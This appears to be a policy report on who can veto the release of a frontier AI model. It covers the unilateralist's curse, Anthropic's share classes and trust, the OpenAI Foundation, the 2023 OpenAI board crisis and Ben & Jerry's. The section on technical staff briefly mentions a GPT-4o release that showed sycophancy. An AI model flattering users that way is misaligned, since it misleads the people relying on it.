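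In their model, each person estimates an action's value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

If any member of a group can veto an action, the member with the lowest estimate of its value decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. In their model, if a release has a true value of +1 and five people hold vetoes, at least one of them will block it about 58% of the time.

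The simplest remedies are to pool evidence before deciding or to accept a majority vote. If neither is possible, each person can demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case where good and bad actions are equally likely. In that case, a person should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54 when two people can act, or above 1 when four can. By the same logic, one of four veto holders should object only if they estimate the value to be below −1.

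This advice is reasonable if the other veto holders have looked at separate evidence, but poor if they all relied on the same faulty test, because their agreement then adds very little. It also assumes that the possible gains and losses are about equal. If a bad release could do far more harm than a good one could do good, a veto holder should object sooner.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters are sometimes right. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most others with access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong.

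### What technical staff bring

The best argument for giving staff a veto is that they make fewer mistakes. Part-time directors are unlikely to know as much about a model as the people who tested it. Suppose a less informed reviewer approves 30% of unsafe models, a tester who worked on the model approves only 10%, and both approve 90% of safe ones. The tester alone would stop almost as many unsafe models as two less informed reviewers with a veto each, and would block about half as many safe ones.

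Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, agrees that employees, including senior people in departments such as engineering and finance, should be good at monitoring a company's managers. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this. Some expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged during hands-on testing. If they had blocked the launch, they would have made the right decision without fully understanding the problem.

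### Shares and groupthink

Staff at AI developers often own shares or options, whose value may depend on the next launch. An engineer's holding is a tiny part of the company but may be most of their wealth. If this financial stake doubled each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model, from 30% to 60%, five reviewers who each held a veto would let through about 8% of unsafe models instead of 0.2%. Staff also do not necessarily side with a safeguarding board against management, as OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023.

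Senior managers and investors usually have even more money at stake than reviewers, though, so the reviewers' financial interest isn't a good reason to leave the decision with managers and investors. A developer could pay its reviewers in cash and have them sell their shares before taking the post. Reviewers at a fast-growing company would give up a lot by selling, and the company might need to compensate them.

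Groupthink is harder to fix. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to people able to take an action leaves out those who never developed the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. Similarly, people who believe that nobody should build frontier AI rarely apply for jobs building it, so even a secret ballot of all technical staff would probably lean towards going ahead. An outside tester with different methods and no career at the company would help balance this, especially if each member recorded a judgment before the group met.

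### Public mandate and careless rivals

Nobody elected the staff of an AI company. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where two of three agents favour an action that will affect millions of people, but almost all of those people oppose it. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally better than a vote among the three agents.

Neither safety staff nor the chief executive is elected, and imposing a risk on the public seems to need a stronger mandate than declining to impose one. But blocking a release can also harm the public, for instance if the model would have sped up medical research. Staff have the strongest claim to decide largely factual questions, such as whether a model has crossed a published danger threshold or whether its safeguards work, and a much weaker claim to decide how much danger the public should accept.

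A veto can also make a careful developer fall behind less careful ones, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Any developer with a capable enough model can release it, so the company most willing to release tends to decide for the whole industry. Bostrom and colleagues observe that obeying national laws may not solve this kind of problem, because the country most in favour of an action is the most likely to allow it. An internal veto has a similar limit, since it restrains only the company that adopts it.

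If a rival will release a comparable model next month, blocking a dangerous model prevents less harm and releasing a safe one does less good, because people will soon have the rival's model anyway. The developer's lost revenue doesn't shrink in the same way, so the developer will tend to see competition as a stronger reason to launch than the public should. Competition is a stronger objection to a veto that often blocks safe models. In the earlier example, individual vetoes would stop about 41% of a company's safe releases, compared with about 8% under the two-objection rule.

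### A veto changes who gets the job

When a post carries a veto, managers have more reason to fill it with someone agreeable. An advisory post without a veto may therefore go to someone more independent, who may do more good than the veto holder would.

Suppose an independent adviser would object to 70% of unsafe models, and executives follow the advice 80% of the time. Then 44% of unsafe models are released. If a more compliant person with a binding veto would object to only 40% of unsafe models, 60% are released. But if executives follow the adviser only half the time, 65% are released, and the compliant veto holder is slightly better. With these numbers, the adviser is the better choice only if executives follow the advice more than about 57% of the time.

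Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 paper points to a related risk when the person at the top chooses both a successor and a subordinate. Both posts are then more likely to go to competent people, or both to incompetent ones, than in an organisation where each person chooses their own successor. A chief executive who is poor at judging danger may also be poor at choosing someone to catch the resulting mistakes.

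The selection problem is therefore mostly a reason not to let management appoint the veto holders. If technical staff elected them, managers who wanted compliant veto holders would have to influence the whole electorate through hiring and promotion, which is slower and more visible than choosing one person. However, staff might elect popular colleagues who aren't careful testers.

### Can staff agree with each other?

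A more basic problem is the difficulty of making decisions together, which Hansmann thinks is the main reason employees rarely own large companies, even though they seem well placed to monitor managers. People have to spend time informing each other, arguing and forming coalitions. The decisions may also be poor, because a majority vote reflects the preference of the member in the middle even when a minority has far more at stake, and because whoever controls the agenda can influence the result. These problems get worse as people's interests diverge.

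Employee-owned firms therefore tend to belong to people who do very similar work, such as the drivers at a bus company or the senior partners at a law firm. Some leading law firms used to divide profits among partners strictly by age, apparently to avoid arguments about who deserved more. Hansmann admits that there is little rigorous evidence on the size of these costs and that their exact sources are unclear.

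The technical staff of an AI developer are much less alike. They include safety researchers, people who train models and engineers who build products, and only some joined early enough to own valuable shares. But holding a safety veto requires much less agreement than owning the company would, because they only have to agree on whether a particular model is safe enough to release, not on pay or strategy.

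Universities offer a rough precedent for this kind of limited power. In *Lawyers' and Law Professors' Experience with Worker Governance*, McDonnell (2025) describes how law professors have much control over faculty hiring and the curriculum, while trustees and administrators control the budget. The arrangement is common, though McDonnell notes that it excludes administrative assistants and other staff. A veto held only by engineers and researchers would similarly exclude most of a developer's other employees.

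McDonnell also disputes Hansmann's wider argument. He thinks worker governance is costly partly because it is rare, and that lawyers, bankers and others would learn to make it work better if it were more common. Hansmann doubts that unfamiliarity is the problem, because many of the professionals who advise companies part-own their own firms. McDonnell replies that these advisers see self-government as a privilege of professionals and don't think of offering it to ordinary workers. Neither argument has much bearing on a veto over a single kind of decision, where agreement should be easier to reach.

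Hansmann's argument is a reason to choose members with similar interests, and the error calculations are a reason to choose members with different evidence. A developer could do both by choosing people who care equally about preventing a catastrophe but test for danger in different ways. This works less well if each member is an expert in a different danger, because under a two-objection rule the only member who understands a danger can't block the model alone. In that case, giving the relevant specialist an individual veto may be worth the false alarms.

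## Can trusts and special shares protect a safety decision from investors?

Trusts and special shares can stop investors from replacing the people who make safety decisions, but they can't make those people cautious. Anthropic is the clearest current case. When it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, it gave outside shareholders so few votes that they cannot remove the board for delaying a launch. Most of the voting power went to Anthropic's co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the share structure doesn't oblige either to stop a dangerous model.

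### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for the listing, describes five classes of common stock. Classes F and T have one share each.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders, employees and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
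| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class T share lets the trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. At first, the trust could elect only one of five. Morley and colleagues explain that this number was set to grow to a majority as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

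The Class F share decides nearly everything else that shareholders vote on, including the other three board seats, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. Anthropic warns in the filing that people who hold only Class A stock will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but they will keep their 50.1% of the vote.

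Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two weak points in that majority. If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes. A safety dispute that divided the founders could therefore let ordinary shareholders choose three directors. The share also disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow a hostile investor who wanted the seats that ordinary shares elect, and the trust would still elect the majority of the board.

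Some of Anthropic's largest investors have no ordinary vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N shares, which generally become voting stock only if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

Investors seem to have accepted these terms without much difficulty. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' class before the listing. Such arrangements are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors will apparently give up votes to own part of a company they want badly enough. A developer in that position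 could probably also have asked for a firmer safety right, such as a charter clause requiring an independent body to consent to each release.

### How the trust could affect a launch

The trust cannot order Anthropic to withhold a model. Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly, through the directors it elects.

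Suppose testers find on Monday that a model due out on Thursday can break into hospital networks. The trustees hear about it and call the four directors they elected. If all four want to wait, they can outvote the other three directors and order management to delay. If one disagrees, the board may vote four to three for release. The trustees would then have to remove that director, find a replacement and get the board to vote again, which would be very hard by Thursday.

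In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. It said the trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to evaluate future models carefully, rather than putting first place in the market above everything else. This might well improve decisions over several years, since directors who know that the trust can replace them have some reason to share its concerns, but it would help much less in a dispute about one launch.

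Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The first might cover handing a powerful model to another company, but presumably not an ordinary release, in which customers use a model that stays on servers Anthropic controls.

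It isn't clear that a release has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have elected both of them to the board. They could presumably ask the full board to consider a launch that worried them, but only if they heard about it.

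The trust has also been slow to use its power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given trust-elected directors a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the following month, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. Kingston, a business ethics professor, considered that year whether the trust really elected a majority of the board and answered "Kinda". Filling the seat was the trust's own job, so investors had not caused the gap.

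### The director employees may vote on

Class E is the only class of stock reserved for Anthropic's employees. It gives them no share of the profits. According to Popular AI, Class E votes cover specified protections, so the stock doesn't give employees a general vote on how Anthropic is run, and there is no indication that they can use it to approve or block a model.

News reports about the listing describe one matter that can go to an employee vote, the designated seat held by one of the trust's four directors. A board committee can reportedly refuse the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove the director without cause, and let employees decide. This procedure is less certain than the rest of the structure, but other accounts are consistent with it. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Mowshowitz (2026),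 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

If the reports are right, a dispute might go like this. The board votes four to three to release a model that testers consider dangerous. Three of the trust's directors vote against the release, but the director in the designated seat joins the three the founders elected. The trustees decide to remove that director without cause. The committee refuses, so the question goes to the employees.

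If the employees support the trustees, the director leaves. The trustees then propose a successor, whom the committee could also refuse. Once someone who shares the trustees' view takes the seat, the board could vote four to three to withdraw the model. If the employees support the committee, the director stays and the release goes ahead. The process would probably take weeks, and customers could be using the model throughout unless the board agreed to wait.

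Employees vote on a director, who may later support or oppose any number of releases, but they never vote on the model itself. The designated seat still matters a good deal, because the trust would freely choose only three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders elect. In a serious conflict between founders and trustees, the employees could decide which side has a majority on the board.

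The founders may also have some influence over when employees get to vote. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and governance committee. If that is the committee that can challenge the trust's choice, a co-founder will help decide whether to challenge it.

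The electorate also appears to include people outside the technical staff, in sales, law and finance, who may know little about a model's dangers but often own shares whose value depends on its success. They might side with the founders against the trust, and the process for removing a reckless director could also be used to remove a cautious one.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees who join a rival lose their Class E stock. This stops competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's board, which seems sensible. But an engineer who resigns over safety and joins OpenAI also loses the vote, so many such resignations would leave voters who are more comfortable with management's decisions.

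### Could investors abolish the trust?

For years, the main objection to the trust was that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could abolish it without the trustees' consent. Critics argued that trustees who knew this would avoid provoking investors and might never use their powers. Outsiders couldn't tell how easy it would be to abolish the trust, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

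Anthropic defended these "failsafe" provisions by saying that the trust was an experiment, and that someone other than the trustees needed to be able to fix its design if it turned out to be bad. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer changes by then and to have more at stake. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference site, gives the final threshold as 85% of the voting power, starting one year after the trust's rights were due to be fully phased in. It dates that phase-in to November 2024, so the 85% rule would have started in November 2025.

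The word "powerless" is too strong, because abolishing the trust would take 85% of the votes. Investors holding just over 15% could block the move, and any attempt during a safety dispute would attract a lot of attention. The critics had a stronger case about secrecy, since outsiders in 2024 had little way to check what else the agreement allowed.

Later disclosures supported the trust's defenders. In the charter in force just before the listing, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. The means of dissolving the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Later in October, Anthropic published its agreements with the trust and the founders as exhibits to its registration statement.

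Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure after the listing needs substantial agreement from several parties. If the old 85% threshold still applies and counts the votes from the founders' new Class F share, the other shareholders have at most 49.9% and cannot abolish the trust without the founders. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. Part of that would come from their own Class A stock, about 240 million shares each when Anthropic filed for the listing.

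Under that rule, investors could no longer threaten the trust on their own, but the founders still could if most investors supported them. Trustees who wanted to stop a launch would have more to fear from the executives who planned it than from Amazon or Google. The rule helps if the main danger is pressure from shareholders, but it does little about pressure from management.

Much also depends on who the trustees are. Frazier called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees now serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and choose their successors by majority vote after notifying the nominating and governance committee. This makes it hard for investors to install a friendly trustee, but a small group that selects its own members may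 become cautious about confronting the company it oversees.

The first trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems under human control. At the time of the listing, one of the five seats was empty and none of the four serving trustees came from that field. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

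Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That seems fair, although Bernanke has made unpopular decisions in a crisis, and Stubbs can probably follow a technical argument about a model. Trustees without a background in AI safety will need good advice from people who have one, many of whom work for Anthropic.

### The OpenAI Foundation

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit has more control over its company than Anthropic's trust does. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, whereas the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven. The Foundation can also stop a release through its Safety and Security Committee without first replacing any directors.

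However, the foundation has a stronger financial reason than the trust to approve launches, because it owns 26% of the company, while the trust's special share carries no claim on profits. The money would go to charitable work rather than to the foundation's directors, but they may see a long delay as a loss to the causes they fund. That concern could be harder to resist than personal greed.

The same people also fill many of the seats on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that under those conditions "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Aprill still considers the final settlement better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants and had little control over the business. A director who sits on both boards knows what the company is planning, but must judge on the foundation's behalf a plan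 that he or she may already have supported on the company's board.

OpenAI has made a little progress on separating the boards. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, as a director. He observes the company's board meetings but has no vote there. He appears to be the second separate director OpenAI had promised the attorneys general, alongside Zico Kolter. The two cannot outvote the rest of the foundation's board, but they can hear about a launch without having helped to plan it.

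The law professor Jesse Fried objects to arrangements that give directors too much freedom. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the independent directors of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's could harm its owner, Unilever, as much as they liked and "couldn't easily be removed". Fortune finds the same problem in OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring, when nonprofit directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still controls the company's board, so the criticism still seems to apply.

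Fried has a point, since protecting a board from investors also protects it when its judgment is poor. An arrangement like California's, which lets a public official go to court over broken commitments, provides some accountability without giving investors control. But legal authority may not be enough to make a board's decision last. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had every right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but they took him back after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Employees can still make the same threat after the restructuring.

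### What a listing changes

Anthropic's new shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, which can lower the price. A lower share price reduces the value of employees' pay and makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing stock. Executives may therefore worry about how the market will react to a delay, even though no shareholder can dismiss them for it.

For the moment, the listing has probably made a delay easier to afford. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, so the new money would cover them even without revenue. Over the longer term, however, Anthropic can meet its total commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, only by selling a great deal of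 AI or raising more money.

Some of Anthropic's investors also have influence through contracts. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and $10 billion of Google's financing was still undrawn after the listing. A long enough pause could cause Anthropic to miss a target and lose access to money when it most needed it. Zinner adds that the existence of such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. If a supplier did, its lack of voting shares wouldn't weaken that pressure.

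The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and safety. While Anthropic was private, a shareholder needed a 2% stake to sue, which would be worth about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing. Now $2 million in stock is enough, or about 22,500 shares at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. The suit could claim that the board was too cautious or too reckless.

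Most of these suits would be hard to win, because the public benefit form protects informed and disinterested directors who choose a costly delay. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had a duty to accept a very high offer even if they thought Musk would be a bad owner, while a public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed that concern against the price. The form has been little tested at a company of Anthropic's size, because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller.

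The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press in the same story that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. A board can measure the sales lost to a delay within weeks, but it may never see the harm the delay prevented. Directors who answer to a trust rather than to shareholders should find it easier to accept a measurable loss for a benefit they may never see, if the trustees support them.

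A listing also lets employees turn shares into cash. On November 27, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them the same day for about $90 to $92 each. Rao's *SEC Form 4* shows that the sale raised about $75 million and left Rao with more than 13 million shares and options. Few employees will hold this much, but many who joined early could now become rich enough never to need another job.

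Selling stock could make staff more willing to object to a launch. An engineer who has already sold enough to live on has little to lose by voting against the founders' preferred director or resigning. A colleague who joined last year and is still waiting to receive most of their shares has more to lose if a delay lowers the share price. However, the employees with the least to lose may also be the most likely to retire before a safety dispute happens.

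## What happened when safeguarding boards defied managers and owners?

OpenAI's board lost to the company's staff within five days of dismissing its chief executive in November 2023. Safeguarding boards at other companies have tended to lose more slowly, to owners who funded the companies and could wait. These disputes give some idea of how a safety veto would fare against determined opponents, though none of them was about a blocked AI model.

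### What OpenAI's board could do

When OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, it put its original nonprofit's board in control. OpenAI (2019) said the company's first duty was to its charter, a statement of its mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting this "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and the paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

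By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. The bylaws allowed any four members to remove a director without notice or a formal meeting.

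Three other directors had left earlier that year, which made Altman's removal possible. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with him (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

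The board announced the decision on Friday. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), it said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day, as did three senior researchers.

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had received almost no warning, but its first public response was fairly calm. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and remained committed to "Mira and the team".

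Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return and the directors discussed it with him. The board also talked briefly to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. At one meeting, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman, which would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

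On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The board refused to reinstate Altman and hired Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

By early Monday, Nadella had announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. OpenAI employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, a board member, also signed.

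By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though other counts differ slightly. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still holding out. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman.

The old directors got some concessions in return. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get theirs back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

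### What participants still dispute

Nobody seriously disputes that the board had the right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for the new board. It concluded that the previous board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", so the board was allowed to dismiss him without being obliged to.

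OpenAI also reported in its summary of the review that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It said they had not expected to destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). OpenAI never published a full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions.

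It is less clear whether the dismissal was about safety. WilmerHale found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Toner testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Field adds that some of the alleged omissions concerned OpenAI's safety processes.

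These accounts overlap, because directors who rely on a chief executive to tell them about safety tests have a safety problem if they can't trust what they hear, even if every current product is safe. But the board was not trying to stop a particular model.

The dispute came closest to a release decision in an argument over GPT-4 Turbo and the DSB, a board that reviewed the safety of models before deployment. In a 52-page memo to the outside directors, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the review. Sutskever later testified that he had heard this from Murati, had never asked Kwon about it, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

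Sutskever had sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. That fear may have been reasonable, but the secrecy left few people able to correct any mistakes in the memo before the directors acted.

Participants also disagree about Altman's honesty. Murati testified that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She called her concerns "completely management related", however. Altman told the jury that he was honest. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard second-hand that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had brought them too late, so its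 verdict doesn't show whom it believed.

### Why a valid power failed

The board could decide who ran OpenAI, but it could not make employees stay. Most of the company's value lay in people who knew how to build its models, and they could do the same work elsewhere. Employees had agreed in the purple box to put the mission ahead of their financial returns, but they could still resign.

Employees, rather than Microsoft, decided the outcome. Microsoft had no vote on the board, and on Friday it had promised to keep working with Murati's team. If the staff had stayed, the directors would still have had a company to run, though perhaps with an unhappy investor. Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that he signed the letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. On Monday morning Murati told a Microsoft executive that they were close to having the board resign, and cited Sutskever's signature as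 a reason to think so.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more believable, because the whole staff could move together and keep working for Altman. An engineer who resigns in protest usually gives up a salary and may find that everyone else has stayed. Signing was also easy, because the letter said only that employees "may choose to resign". Nobody knows how many would have left, but if even a third of the signatories had, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people.

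Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let employees sell some of their stock. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned. However, employees had other reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, some may have feared retaliation if they didn't support him, and the board had shown them no evidence against him.

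The directors could have prepared better. Murati had supplied much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, so her public support might have persuaded many colleagues, but she did not give it. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. If the board had agreed on a willing successor in advance and explained its reasons on Friday, fewer people would probably have signed. Even that might not have been enough, given the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

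Blocking a launch should be easier than dismissing a popular chief executive. It leaves the company's leaders in place and usually threatens less of the employees' wealth, and directors can cite a test result that technical staff can judge for themselves. But if directors blocked the company's most valuable model for a year, employees might well react as they did in 2023.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried's observation that Altman is still in charge, while the directors who cared about safety and leading researchers have left. This describes what followed fairly, though Altman's dismissal may not have caused all of it. Sutskever, for example, testified that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new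 company better.

### Boards and staff at other companies

Other organisations have tried to protect a mission or a profession from whoever owned the business. Their arrangements differed in who could go to court and how much they depended on the owner's money.

| Organisation | Power on paper | Who could enforce it | Who paid the bills | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI before 2025 | The nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's leaders | The board, with state attorneys general overseeing the nonprofit | Investors, above all Microsoft, and customers | From 2019; the board reversed its dismissal of Altman within five days in 2023 |
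| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors protected the brand and its social mission | The directors tried; in 2026 a judge ruled that they could not sue for the company | Unilever, then Magnum | About two decades before an open break in 2021; the independent directors were gone by January 2026 |
| The Times | Independent directors had to approve the hiring and dismissal of editors | The British government | Rupert Murdoch's company | From 1981 to 2022, though the first editor lasted only a year |
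| DeepMind | None beyond a promised ethics board | Nobody outside Google | Google | Google never granted the independence the founders sought |
| Le Monde | Journalists held a blocking stake, and since 2019 have had a say over new controlling owners | The journalists' society and its allies, as shareholders | Readers and advertisers, with new owners' capital from 2010 | From 1951 to 2010; the narrower right dates from 2019 |

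### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever and Magnum

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the ice cream maker's founders insisted on an independent board with authority to protect the brand and its reputation. The independent directors chose their own successors, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The arrangement worked for about twenty years without a public fight.

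In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because it wanted to end sales in the occupied West Bank. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and that US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, though some of that loss probably had other causes, such as the company's unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business.

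Unilever bypassed the directors in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the licensee, Avi Zinger, with permanent rights to the brand there. The sale left the directors unable to carry out the decision they had announced. The board sued, arguing that the sale broke the 2000 merger agreement, as Fortune (2022) reported. A judge declined to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled that December.

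A second lawsuit began in 2024. The board accused Unilever of blocking its political statements and later of forcing out the brand's chief executive. Unilever replied that it had acted within its contractual rights, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake.

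The owners then pressured the directors and withheld money. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, moved to join the lawsuit that December, after Unilever and Magnum stopped providing approved funding. McQuiston (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* that the court later allowed it to join.

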